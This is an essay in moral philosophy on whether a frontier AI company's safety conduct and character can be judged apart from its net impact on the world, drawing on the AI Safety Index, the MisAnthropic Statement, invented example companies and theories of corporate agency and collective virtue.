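# Can an AI company's moral character be judged apart from whether its existence does good?

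## What is being judged when an AI company is called safe or responsible?

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral. Many people who run or study these companies think the technology could do enormous harm, possibly even cause human extinction, and outside groups now grade how responsibly each company handles that danger. An older argument, about whether the world would be better if a given company did not exist, is still unresolved. Whether the grading makes sense in the meantime is a question of moral philosophy as much as of AI policy, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to work for, invest in or regulate such a company.

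The two kinds of verdict can seem to contradict each other. In July 2026 the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. In November, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which contains the line "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories range from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible. Some people were involved in both documents. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, was one of the index's seven reviewers and signed the statement. The Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its president, Anthony Aguirre,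 also signed it.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what Krueger gave Anthropic. The best company in a weak field may also still be bad. No company got above a C- for existential safety, the part of the index that covers keeping highly advanced AI under control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Both judgments are about how well a company behaves.

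The harder case is a critic who could give the company the top grade and still want it gone. Mikhail Samin comes close to this in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*. He allows that some people at Anthropic do very useful safety work, but he also holds that its participation in the race "makes everyone fall dead sooner and with a higher probability". Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), thinks the company is good for the world in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. Neither is impartial, since Samin signed the statement and Carlsmith was about to start a job at Anthropic. But both are arguing about the difference Anthropic makes to the world, which a grade for testing or transparency does not settle.

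### Four objects of judgement

Someone who calls an AI company responsible could have at least four things in mind.

*Safety conduct* is what a company does about risk, given that it operates. The term takes the company's existence as fixed and covers only what it does next. Safety conduct includes whether the company tests models for dangerous abilities before release, whether it protects whistleblowers, and whether it has and follows a safety framework, meaning published rules for which dangers trigger which precautions. A conduct rating, such as the Future of Life Institute's, is a published score of these practices.

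*Safety character* is a company's settled tendency to notice risks, give them weight and act on them, even when it loses something by doing so. Conduct is evidence of character, but the same conduct can have different causes. The Future of Life Institute said that Alibaba Cloud's and Z.ai's ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment and owe less to the companies' own safety leadership. If that is right, a change in the rules could quickly change their conduct. A single lapse also does not prove that a company has a bad character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* attributes to the philosopher Elizabeth Beardsley the point that blaming someone need not involve judging their whole character.

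The *participation decision* is the choice to found, or keep running, a company that builds frontier AI. Specific people make this choice, given what they know and what alternatives they have, and they make it again each time they raise money and continue. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2026), asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition, and he has no confident answer.

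*Net impact* is how much better or worse the world is with the company than it would have been without it. Unlike the other three, it is not an action or trait of the company, and much of it depends on how rivals, legislators, investors and criminals respond to the company.

Ordinary criticism mixes these. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the charge that Anthropic "races to build" the self-improving AI it warns about concerns the participation decision and arguably its conduct. The charge that it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" concerns conduct. According to Constantin, the organisers meant Anthropic's removal in February of its commitments to pause unilaterally; the index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges. The word "reckless" is about character, and so is the warning from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety,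 about a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the statement, presents the target as a disconnect between safety branding and behaviour, which can be checked by comparing what the company says with what it does. The signatories do not claim in the statement that the world would be better if Anthropic had never existed. A person could sign it while doubting that, although a reader could easily think they had claimed it.

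### Actual, expected and counterfactual consequences

Net impact sounds like a single quantity. In practice people use the phrase for several.

Actual consequences are what follows from a choice. Expected consequences are an average over everything that might follow, with each outcome weighted by its probability on the evidence available when someone chose. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism* gives the example of a doctor who can use a procedure that causes ten minutes of pain for certain, or one that causes no pain with probability 0.9 and twenty minutes with probability 0.1. The expected pain of the risky procedure is 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, so the doctor should pick it. One patient in ten will then suffer for twenty minutes instead of ten, even though the choice was right in expectation.

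Some philosophers who judge acts by their actual results accept the odd-sounding idea of "blameless wrongdoing", which separates the verdict on an act from the verdict on the person who did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes a case in which Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and a freak accident kills the teenager on the way. These philosophers say that Alice acted wrongly but is not to blame, because her motives were good and she could not have foreseen the crash.

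Counterfactual consequences bring in a comparison. Suppose criminals use a company's model to steal $100 million, and that without the company they would have used a rival's model and stolen $130 million. The company's product played a part in a very large theft, and yet people lost $30 million less because the company existed. The description of what would have happened without the company is the counterfactual baseline. If the rival's model would have refused to help, and the criminals had no other way in, the same company made people $100 million worse off. In symbols:

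net impact = V(world with the company) − V(world without the company)

Here V stands for how good a world is, all things considered. Expected net impact uses the expected value of each V instead. Some invented numbers show how easily the sign changes. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe without some company is 20%. The company adds three percentage points by speeding up the race and removes five by producing safety research that rivals adopt. The chance falls to 18%, and if nothing else matters, the company's expected net impact is positive. Now suppose the rivals mostly ignore the research, so that it removes only two points. The chance rises to 21% and the company is harmful in expectation, even though its staff may have done exactly the same work.

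If a catastrophe happens, it might have happened without the company too. Nobody can observe the world without the company, so its net impact remains an estimate even with perfect records and complete hindsight. Carlsmith reports that he imagines the AI landscape with and without Anthropic, and feels worse about the one without it. He also weighs specific benefits and harms, but it is hard to do any impact assessment (an attempt to estimate a company's net impact) without some imagined comparison of this kind.

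### Four invented companies

Suppose four companies build models of about equal power. Alder and Birch are careful. They run the same thorough tests, delay launches when the tests go badly, and would keep doing so even if they lost customers as a result. Cedar and Dogwood are careless. They launch first and read the incident reports later, if at all.

Alder enters a field that is already full of equally skilled rivals. It doesn't speed up development, the rivals copy its testing methods, and the world is better off as a result. Birch enters when there is only one other developer, which is moving slowly. Its arrival, helped by its reassuring reputation, attracts investors and starts a race, and dangerous models appear years before anyone knows how to control them. Cedar's sloppy launch causes an embarrassing accident that kills no one, and an alarmed legislature finally passes the safety law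 it had been delaying. Dogwood's launches push its competitors to cut their own testing to keep up.

| Pair | Safety conduct and character | Net impact |
|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch | Same: both careful | Differs: Alder helps, Birch harms |
| Alder and Cedar | Differs: only Alder is careful | Same: both help |
| Alder and Dogwood | Differs: only Alder is careful | Differs: Alder helps, Dogwood harms |
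| Birch and Cedar | Differs: only Birch is careful | Differs: Cedar helps, Birch harms |
| Birch and Dogwood | Differs: only Birch is careful | Same: both harm |
| Cedar and Dogwood | Same: both careless | Differs: Cedar helps, Dogwood harms |

Birch ranks above Cedar in a conduct rating but below it in an impact assessment, so anyone who wants one overall ranking has to decide whether conduct or impact matters more. The two rankings agree on Alder and Dogwood, and if every real company resembled one of those, people might never notice that they were using two standards.

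The table leaves out the participation decision, and judging that decision depends on what Birch's founders knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family in which three people serve rotten meat. Bob could have noticed the rot but was not paying attention. Carol notices it and serves the meat anyway, hoping nobody will get sick. Their son Don does not know enough about food to realise that rotten meat is dangerous. If Birch's founders were like Don, and had no way to know that their arrival would start a race, they still seem careful despite the bad result. If they were like Carol, it is strange to call the company careful at all, because it tested every model painstakingly but knowingly went ahead with the riskiest thing it ever did. If they were like Bob, they failed to notice a large risk, and noticing risks is part of safety character.

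The four companies are good evidence that safety conduct, narrowly defined, can be separated from net impact, but much weaker evidence that character can be separated from the decision to participate.

### Three things "coherent" can mean

People who ask whether it is coherent to judge a company's character apart from its effects may be asking about any of three things.

One question is whether the two judgements can vary independently, so that all four companies are possible. A believable story for each company is enough to show this, but not to show that the two judgements are unrelated in practice. Carefulness might usually make companies helpful, with Birch a rare exception, or it might usually attract the money and talent that drive a race.

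Judging the two apart can also mean knowing one without knowing the other. A reviewer can learn about a company's conduct from test results, published rules and the testimony of former staff without estimating what the world would look like if the company vanished. But an estimate of net impact that ignored safety conduct would usually be poor, because how carefully a company works is one cause of its effects on the world. Character and impact can also be independent even when a reviewer cannot discern a company's character. Two companies with quite different characters might have identical public records if neither has yet faced a choice in which caution required a large sacrifice.

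The remaining question is whether someone can reasonably act on one judgement and set the other aside. Carlsmith argues something like this about his own job, saying that whether Anthropic as a whole does good is not decisive for whether he should work there, provided that his own work does good. Samin, who thinks the company does harm, also distinguishes between kinds of work there. He tells people not to work on making its models more capable but takes no strong position on alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Both men are discussing one employee's choice. A government deciding whether to let any company build such systems can hardly ignore net impact, though it might still use a conduct rating to decide which companies to inspect first.

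### Three families of ethical theory, and where people stand

Consequentialism is the view that whether something is morally right or good depends only on consequences. *Varieties of Consequentialism* distinguishes objective consequentialists, who rank outcomes by their actual value, from subjective consequentialists, who rank them by their expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* includes versions that assess character traits and institutions, as well as acts, by their consequences.

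Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results, and that a promise can bind a person whatever the consequences of keeping it. In the standard example, a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think the surgeon must not do it.

Virtue ethics starts from what makes a person's character good. On this view, a virtue such as honesty, courage or practical wisdom is a stable disposition to see what matters in a situation and respond to it well. Aristotle, the best-known source of virtue ethics, held people responsible for their characters as well as their actions.

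People who defend the separation usually have in mind a role-relative judgement, a judgement of how well someone fills a role, whether or not the role should exist. The philosophers Peter Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson pointed out that calling something a good poison does not imply that it is good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. "Responsible AI company" might work in the same way. An investor or a regulator could then learn something useful about Birch from the phrase without taking it to mean that the world needed Birch.

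Opponents want a judgement that counts everything, including whether the role should exist. Some think the decision to take part is the largest part of a company's safety conduct, so no amount of later testing can make up for it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* states this position bluntly in its title. A consequentialist can reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. If a trait is good only when its effects are good, and Birch's carefulness reassured the investors who funded the race, then carefulness was a bad trait in Birch.

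So8res takes a middle position. He leaves open whether it can be right to build the technology, but insists that anyone who builds it must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By that standard, a critic could fault a company's character without first working out its net impact, but would still have to look at what the company does about the race it has joined.

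A more basic objection would undercut both camps, because both treat a company as a moral agent, something that can act for moral reasons and be fairly praised or blamed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute between philosophers who accept this about organisations and philosophers who think that only individual people can bear moral responsibility. If the individualists are right, Birch has no character to assess, and only the people who founded it and work there can be called careful or reckless.

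## Can a company be a moral agent?

Defenders of corporate moral agency ask what any moral agent must have, and then whether a company could have it. They do not claim that a company has everything an adult human has. *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, by Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, points out that such a claim would fail at once, because companies do not love or fear as people do. Business ethicists have argued about corporate moral agency since the late 1970s, and *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, by Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues, says they have not reached a consensus.

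It is easier to show that a company is an agent of some kind. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of what it represents. Someone who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen and walks there is an intentional agent. The definition doesn't require a brain or feelings, so a robot can meet it. A company might also meet it if it aims to release a model by spring, has test reports showing a flaw, and reassigns forty engineers to fix it.

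List argues that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" may be more than shorthand for what its managers or shareholders intend. He notes that economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as a single actor, much as scholars of international relations treat states. If nobody can explain a thing's behaviour without crediting it with some property, that is a provisional reason to think it has the property, and physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds. The argument does not make every crowd an agent, because treating the pedestrians on a street as one actor explains nothing about them.

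Much depends on the word "indispensable". With enough time and access, someone might explain a model launch by going through the emails of everyone involved. The company-level explanation would be shorter, and it would still work if half of them had been different people, but that may make it only convenient, not indispensable. List also says that being a moral agent takes more than being an intentional one. A cat acts on beliefs and desires, but few people think it can do wrong.

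### French's decision structure

The modern debate began with a 1979 article by the philosopher Peter French. He took from Donald Davidson the idea that an event is someone's action if, under some true description, they did it intentionally. French found such descriptions for companies in what he called the corporation's internal decision structure. This structure consists of a chart of who holds which post and what each may decide, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a required vote, and others are matters of policy.

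Suppose a safety team reports that a new model is below every danger threshold in the company's safety framework, a committee endorses the report, and the chief executive approves the release. These people also have private motives. The head of the safety team may want to go home, and the chief executive may want to embarrass a rival. On French's view, the company's reason for releasing the model is the one that counts under its policy, that the model passed, and not either of these motives. If the chief executive had put the same model online without anyone's approval, the release would have been the chief executive's act and arguably not the company's.

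The same structure explains how a company outlasts its staff. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes French's distinction between an aggregate, such as the crowd at a car accident, and a conglomerate, which has procedures for making decisions and admitting members. Blame for what an aggregate does is divided among the people in it, while a conglomerate is itself to blame for what it does.

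Critics have said that this is a difference of degree, and that official charts often misdescribe how companies make decisions. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. A defender of French can say that the real structure included the leverage of staff and investors, whatever the chart showed. This reply preserves the theory but makes a company's decision structure much harder for an outsider to identify.

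### Three directors and one release

Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* argues that there are group agents "over and above the individual agents who compose them", in an account meant to be free of mystery. Pettit's argument starts from a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (Strudler 2023) traces the puzzle to 1993 work by Kornhauser and Sager.

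A board of three directors might agree on a rule that the company will release a model if and only if its tests and safeguards are both adequate.

| | Tests adequate? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's own views are consistent. If the company copied the majority on each question, it would tell a regulator that the tests are adequate, that the safeguards are adequate, that it releases a model whenever both are adequate, and that it will not release this one. These statements cannot all be true. The board has to give one of them up, as a person who noticed the conflict would, because it must release the model or hold it back, give its staff a reason, and base later decisions on this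 one.

The board could decide based on the votes on the premises. The company would then release the model, although two of the three directors think it should not. The board could instead decide based on the vote on release, but the company would then have to state officially that the tests or the safeguards fall short, although two of the three directors accept the tests and two accept the safeguards. The board could also let Director A decide everything, and the company's views would then be A's views.

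Other boards can face the same dilemma. If three directors answered both questions by tossing coins, six of the 64 equally likely combinations of answers would produce it, and the chance rises towards one in four as boards get larger. The problem isn't specific to majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual views, give all members equal weight, settle every question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. So a board that wants to stay consistent cannot always settle a question by its members' answers to that question alone.

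The problem gets worse over time. Suppose the board approves the tests in January and the safeguards in March, and announces both. By May, these decisions commit the company to a release that most of its directors oppose. Pettit concludes that a body that holds itself to its past decisions forms judgements of its own, which nobody could work out by asking each member about the question at hand.

This affects who can be blamed. Suppose the company releases the model because of the premise votes, and the model does serious damage because the safeguards fail. Director B warned about the safeguards. Director C opposed the release, though for the wrong reason. Director A supported it, but had only one vote in three. Each director has some defence, but the company still released a dangerous model after a formal process. If the company is a moral agent, it can be at fault even when no director is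 fully to blame.

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig and others deny that the dilemma reveals any additional agent. The directors' votes and the procedure together completely determine the company's answer. List and Pettit accept that the answer is determined this way, and hold that a group agent depends on its members roughly as a tomato's colour depends on its molecules. The sceptics, as Morrison and colleagues summarise them, hold that the only morally relevant choices are people's choices to design the procedure and to go along with its results. B and C could have resigned or demanded a fresh vote. B could also have foreseen the result and voted against the tests as well, which would have blocked the release. If directors often vote with the outcome in mind like this, the company's view on release will mostly match the majority's. The dilemma is good evidence that a company's position can differ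 from a question-by-question poll of its directors, but weaker evidence that there is another agent to blame.

### Pettit's conditions for responsibility

Even if a company is an agent, it might not be fair to blame it. In "Responsibility Incorporated", Pettit sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. The agent must face a choice in which something of value is at stake, be able to judge the options in terms of that value, and be able to act on that judgement. An agent that wholly lacks either ability is exempt from blame, while one that has it only in part may have an excuse.

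Suppose the safety committee at Alder, the careful company from the four invented examples, receives all test results and recommends for or against each release. The chief executive decides, and can override the committee by giving the board written reasons. The board can reverse the decision.

Alder easily meets the condition about choice. It can release the model, delay it, limit who gets access or abandon it, and its choice may harm or help people. A law forbidding release would remove that option, but few laws settle every detail of how a company tests and launches a model.

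Whether Alder can make the relevant judgements depends on what the committee is told and what it may discuss. If engineers report dangerous results, and the framework allows someone to ask whether a release would be wrong as well as whether it would break a rule, then Alder can form a moral judgement in the only way a group can, by putting the question on an agenda and settling it. If the committee may consider only a fixed list of dangers, Alder can judge only part of its conduct. The committee could be excellent at spotting when a model could help someone make bioweapons, for example, but have no way to ask whether the launch will push rivals to cut corners.

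The chief executive's power to override the committee bears on whether Alder can act on its own moral judgement. Releasing a model against the committee's advice does not by itself show that Alder lacks this ability, because the committee's recommendation is not yet the company's judgement. Alder still meets the condition if the chief executive had to answer the committee's reasons and the board could have stopped the launch. In that case, a bad release is blameworthy. But if every director who objects loses their seat and every objection is filed and ignored, the company can record that a release would be wrong while having no working way to stop it.

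In the most extreme case, a company's founder controls the board, ignores the committee and decides every launch alone. The decision still responds to reasons if the founder does, but naming the company seems to add nothing to an account of who was responsible. Pettit's conditions may therefore hold for one frontier AI company but not another, or for only some of the same company's decisions.

They also have an awkward consequence, which Garrath Williams raises in the collection that Mansell and colleagues introduce. If blame shrinks along with the ability to respond to moral reasons, a company with second-rate executives in a badly regulated country is less responsible for its misdeeds than a well-run one. Cedar could make itself less blameworthy by getting rid of its safety committee. Williams answers that responsibility is something people build together, by setting and enforcing clear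 standards that give companies the ability to behave acceptably. Another answer is to blame Cedar for getting rid of the committee, since it could still judge and act when it made that choice.

### Do only people act and intend?

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that an act belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out with their own body. Companies have no bodies. When an AI company puts a model online, an engineer types the command and an executive intends the release. Velasquez thinks that once we attribute the act to these people, there is nothing left to attribute to the company.

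French would say that one event can have several true descriptions, so typing the command is both the engineer's act and the company's release. Velasquez can accept the second description and still deny that it makes the company blameworthy. The example of the three directors is a better reply because it challenges the idea that the intention must belong to some person. When the votes on the premises settle the matter, the company carries out a release that most of the board does not want. But all three directors intend to follow the procedure, and an individualist can base their case on that intention. Morrison and colleagues doubt that the two sides could ever agree, since they start from opposed views about what adding up human decisions can create.

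Ethical theory does not settle whether a company can be a moral agent. Mansell and colleagues describe two philosophers who both work from Kant but disagree. Amy MacArthur argues that people can deliberate from the standpoint of their group and so arrive at a principle of action whose author is the group itself. Tobey Scharding argues that on Kant's view responsibility is inalienable, so a company cannot take over responsibility for what its members do.

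John Hasnas asks what would follow if Pettit were right that companies are agents. Many people accept that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a say in that government. If a company is an agent with interests of its own, it seems to deserve a vote. The philosophy paper *Zombies Incorporated* reports that Hasnas leaves open whether this refutes corporate agency or means that companies should be able to vote. Most readers will probably take it as a refutation. But the objection fails if a company can have duties without rights, just as an infant has rights without duties. Jon Garthoff, another contributor to the same collection, argues that companies have obligations because their procedures let them weigh reasons, but lack moral standing because they have no experiences. If that is right, someone can blame Meta or Mistral without accepting that either should have a vote.

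### Pirates and electricians

Strudler grants nearly everything that Velasquez denies. He accepts for the sake of argument that groups can have beliefs and intentions, and that Pettit's voting puzzle shows they can. He then asks which people make up the group that did wrong, and argues that in a large corporation that group is never the corporation itself.

Strudler's main example is Volkswagen, where engineers directed by management fitted diesel cars with devices that cheated emissions tests. If the group agent is just Volkswagen's management, blaming "Volkswagen" adds nothing to blaming the managers. For the company to be a separate target of blame, it must include other employees, and most of them were installing windshields, cleaning floors or serving lunch while the company hid the scheme from them. Strudler compares them to the enslaved crew of a ship that three pirates have seized.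 The pirates agree to sail south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew scrubs the deck. The pirates may well be a group agent, but the crew did not decide to go south, authorise it or help to do it, so the group made up of pirates and crew did not turn the ship.

Pettit answers that ordinary employees commit themselves to stand behind what the company's spokespeople say. Strudler thinks this greatly overstates what employees agree to. A Volkswagen electrician agrees to follow a supervisor's orders about wiring, but not necessarily to serve lunch in the canteen, let alone to stand behind a fraud.

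This argument is strong when the wrongdoing is secret. If a few executives at an AI company hid a failed safety test, the recruiters and data-centre electricians had no part in it, and it would be strange to say that they belong to the agent that lied. The argument has less force against the participation decision, because everyone who takes a job at a frontier AI company knows that it builds frontier AI, and most could work elsewhere. They did not make the decision, but they accepted it by joining, which Strudler's crew never did. The staff who forced Altman's return also had power over their company that deckhands lack.

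The charge of redundancy is harder to answer. One reply is that managers leave. Suppose a company promises in 2023 to pause if its models become too dangerous, and by 2026 every executive who made the promise has gone. The old executives can no longer keep it and the new ones never made it, so only the company seems to be bound by it. Strudler could answer that the new executives take over the duty with the job, as a new trustee takes over a trust, and are personally to blame if they break it. That answer works quite well for promises, but less well for faults that nobody in particular introduced, such as a reporting line that has slowly stopped passing on bad news. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, writing about criminal liability, suggests that a company today is the same offender as before if it has kept the organisational flaw that led to the crime. A critic can look for such a flaw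 without knowing who was in charge.

Strudler's question about membership also raises a practical problem for conduct ratings. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and Alibaba Cloud is part of Alibaba. When one of them releases a model, the agent might be the division, the parent company or the small group of people who met to decide on the release. A rating has to name whose conduct it covers, and that name may not match any group that made decisions together.

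### A company feels no guilt

In April 2017 David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured when he was dragged off a United Airlines flight. The airline at first tried to blame him. Morrison and colleagues find it striking how much angrier this denial made people. People do not get indignant at a hurricane in this way, because it cannot answer them.

They use cases like this to develop an account of moral agency that starts with other people's demands. They build on P. F. Strawson, who thought that holding someone responsible means being open to feelings such as resentment and indignation towards them, and on Stephen Darwall, who treats such feelings as claims that call for a reply. On this account, people must be able to have these feelings towards a moral agent and to start a dialogue with it by expressing them. The agent must also recognise the authority of others to make claims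 on it. They add this requirement because psychopaths can talk perfectly well about the wrongs they have done without being moved by them.

Suppose a former employee writes to Cedar's board to say that the company launched a model with a flaw it knew about. People can certainly resent Cedar, but they can start a dialogue with it only if the letter reaches the company's deliberations instead of stopping at the press office. To meet the last requirement, Cedar would have to treat the letter as a complaint it has to answer, not merely as a threat to its reputation. A grudging apology is weak evidence either way. Morrison and colleagues do not say whether any actual company passes. Their account is useful here mostly because it gives outsiders something they can check without settling what a mind is.

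Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a company can have a functional equivalent of guilt, in reply to the objection that an agent that can never feel guilty is not a proper target of blame. After a harmful launch, Alder might admit fault, compensate the victims, give up some revenue to fix the cause, and become quicker to notice similar risks. On their view, if these responses are stable and come from Alder's recognition that it did wrong, Alder has the equivalent of guilt even without the feeling.

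*Zombies Incorporated* argues that companies imitate agency but do not have it. Its argument is that anything with a psychology like ours is owed an important kind of moral concern, and companies are not owed that concern, so they do not have a psychology like ours. The paper's explanation is that companies have no experiences, like the zombies in philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but feel nothing. The paper still recommends treating companies as responsible to a limited extent, partly as a bluff, because this serves human interests and may help companies behave better.

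Darwall would call that a reason of the wrong kind. Morrison and colleagues illustrate the point with a man who thinks it would be useful to resent a woman with severe cognitive impairments. He may act resentful, but if usefulness is his reason, he does not resent her and is not holding her responsible. By the same standard, a regulator who scolds Cedar only because scolding works is managing it rather than holding it responsible, though many regulators would be content with that.

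How much it matters that a company doesn't feel guilt depends on the purpose of blaming it. Blame cannot make a company suffer remorse, but a grade for safety conduct is meant to record whether the company noticed risks and acted on them. The functional equivalent of guilt is relevant evidence of that, even if nobody feels it.

Tim Mulgan, also in the collection that Mansell and colleagues introduce, goes further in letting practical concerns decide the matter. He worries about a future in which powerful groups have no regard for human beings, so he proposes to recognise only morally reliable groups as responsible agents. This might be a sensible rule for granting rights, but it would be a perverse basis for judging AI companies, because we could praise Alder but not blame Dogwood.

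### If companies are not agents

If the sceptics are right, calling Alder careful could mean that its chief executive, directors and safety staff notice risks and act on them, even when that is against their own interests. Scharding recommends this approach for business ethics generally. She breaks a company's action down into what each person contributed, and she uses the Wells Fargo scandal, in which bank staff opened bogus accounts, to show how a workplace's values shape individual decisions. Such a judgement applies only while those people stay at the company, and it is hard to make about an AI company from outside because published documents rarely show who argued for what.

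"Careful" could instead describe a system of rules, much as an inspector who calls a bridge safe is predicting that it will hold, not praising it. Calling Alder careful would then mean that its procedures usually catch dangerous models and stop them, whoever is in charge. That gives a customer or regulator most of what they need to predict what Alder will do next. The article *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* goes further. It argues that corporate social responsibility has achieved so little because companies are treated as moral agents, and that it would do better as a political goal, which would make a new law the useful response to a bad grade.

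If the sceptics are right, nobody could be grateful to Alder itself or betrayed by it, and a broken pledge would be either somebody's lie or a rule that failed. It is also doubtful that a set of rules can have anything as rich as a virtue. But none of the sceptics' arguments makes judging Alder's carefulness any more like judging its net impact.

If companies cannot decide anything, then the decision to participate was made by the people who founded Birch and is made again each year by the people who keep it running. A rating of Birch's carefulness would describe these same people. A critic of the founders would have no corporate procedure to grade instead, and could hardly call them careful without asking why they thought it was safe to start.

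## Can a company have a character, and do AI companies show a stable one?

A company that can make decisions may still have no character. Suppose Cedar, the careless one of the four invented companies, delays a launch for two months because its chief executive watched a frightening documentary. If companies can act at all, Cedar delayed the launch, and perhaps it deserves some credit. But nobody would call it careful or expect it to delay the next launch.

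Someone who calls a company careful is claiming more than that. The company must have the right sort of motive, since delaying to avoid harming people is different from delaying because the data centre flooded. It must also be cautious over time and in varied situations, including when caution costs money. Finally, the caution has to belong to the company and not just to one employee. If Alder is careful only because of one stubborn head of testing, it will stop being careful when she leaves.

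In *A Theory of Collective Virtue*, Baddorf and McKay (2024) call a disposition stable if it endures and broad if it appears in a suitably wide range of circumstances. Stability and breadth come in degrees, so a company, like a person, can be fairly careful. Philosophers disagree more about whether such a disposition belongs to the company itself.

### Passengers and stowaways

Miranda Fricker's *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?* (2009) starts from groups with traits their members seem to lack. For example, the committee of an amateur dramatics society may be devoted to the society's survival even though each member, as a local resident, is sick of losing parking spaces every Thursday evening.

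Fricker explains this with the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment. People make one when they openly commit to doing something as a body, and anyone who then drops out owes the others an explanation. On Fricker's account, a group has a virtue when its members jointly commit to a good end because it is good, and the group reliably achieves it. For some virtues, skill matters more than motive. Four soldiers on night watch, for example, are vigilant if they commit to watching one direction each and do so reliably, whatever they feel about it.

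The members need not all care equally. At Alder, the safety staff might be personally committed to careful testing, while the sales staff would rather launch but go along with the tests at work. Fricker calls people like the sales staff passengers. She thinks a group can have a virtue even if everyone in it is a passenger, as when an appointments committee follows good equal-opportunity procedures in the right spirit but without much enthusiasm. She calls people who do not even go along stowaways. If a committee has a stowaway, then strictly speaking only the members who share the commitment have the virtue, not the committee as a whole.

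That condition is hard for large companies to meet. In *Corporate Vice*, Stephanie Collins objects that a large corporation will very rarely have enough employees who share any joint commitment, and that the theory overlooks how alienated many workers are. An AI company with several thousand staff, some of whom joined for the salary, almost certainly has employees who don't share its commitments. One could apply Fricker's account only to the forty people who decide on launches, but it would then describe their character, which may not be the company's.

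Fricker also denies that rules on paper can have virtues, because procedures have no will and earn no praise or blame until people put them into practice. So a safety framework is not itself careful, however well drafted.

### Does the trait belong to the staff?

Fricker shows that a group's trait can differ from what its members are like at home, but it does not follow that the trait differs from what they are like at work. Someone who cares about the theatre only as a committee member still cares about it. Collins similarly argues that on Fricker's account the traits remain inside individuals.

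The philosopher Sean Cordell thinks that only the members of a group have virtues, not the group itself. Baddorf and McKay present his objection as a dilemma. If having a virtue requires the ability to reflect on whether the trait is worth having, it is hard to see how a company could have one without having a mind. If virtue does not require this, a company's "carefulness" starts to look like the sharpness of a knife, which is useful but not a virtue in the sense that ethicists care about. Cordell would talk about desirable structures instead of collective virtues.

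On this view, Alder's carefulness consists of a testing procedure that works and a staff who use it conscientiously. The view is useful to critics because it makes them ask who could have objected to a launch, and whether the objection would have had any effect under the rules.

Baddorf and McKay reply that a company can be more than a tool like a knife without being a person. It can take an official position on a danger and act on it without having beliefs in the ordinary sense. They also suggest that individuals' reflection might sometimes count as the company's own. If Alder's board met every year to ask whether the benefits of its caution outweighed the drawbacks, and changed the rules based on the answer, it is not obvious what else reflection would require.

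### Character in the routines

Collins looks for a company's character in how it functions: its lines of reporting, decision procedures, unwritten norms and what it rewards. She imagines a firm where one employee is forgetful, another miserly and another selfish. Nobody there is callous, but the firm's procedures combine their failings in a way that makes the firm callous. A different mix of failings could have produced the same trait, so Collins does not identify the trait with the employees' failings.

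Baddorf and McKay use a similar case from Kendy Hess. All the employees of a company called ACME care about the environment. Each department has a sensible reason for adjusting the plan for a new production line, such as cutting costs or reducing workers' exposure to chemicals, but the finished line pollutes a river. ACME is careless because its decision process doesn't bring the less obvious environmental effects to anyone's attention. An AI company could be careless in the same way if one team dropped a slow test, another shortened the monitoring period, a third gave more customers access, and nobody checked the combined result. Baddorf and McKay point out that most careless drivers don't crash on any given trip, and the AI company would likewise be careless even if no accident followed.

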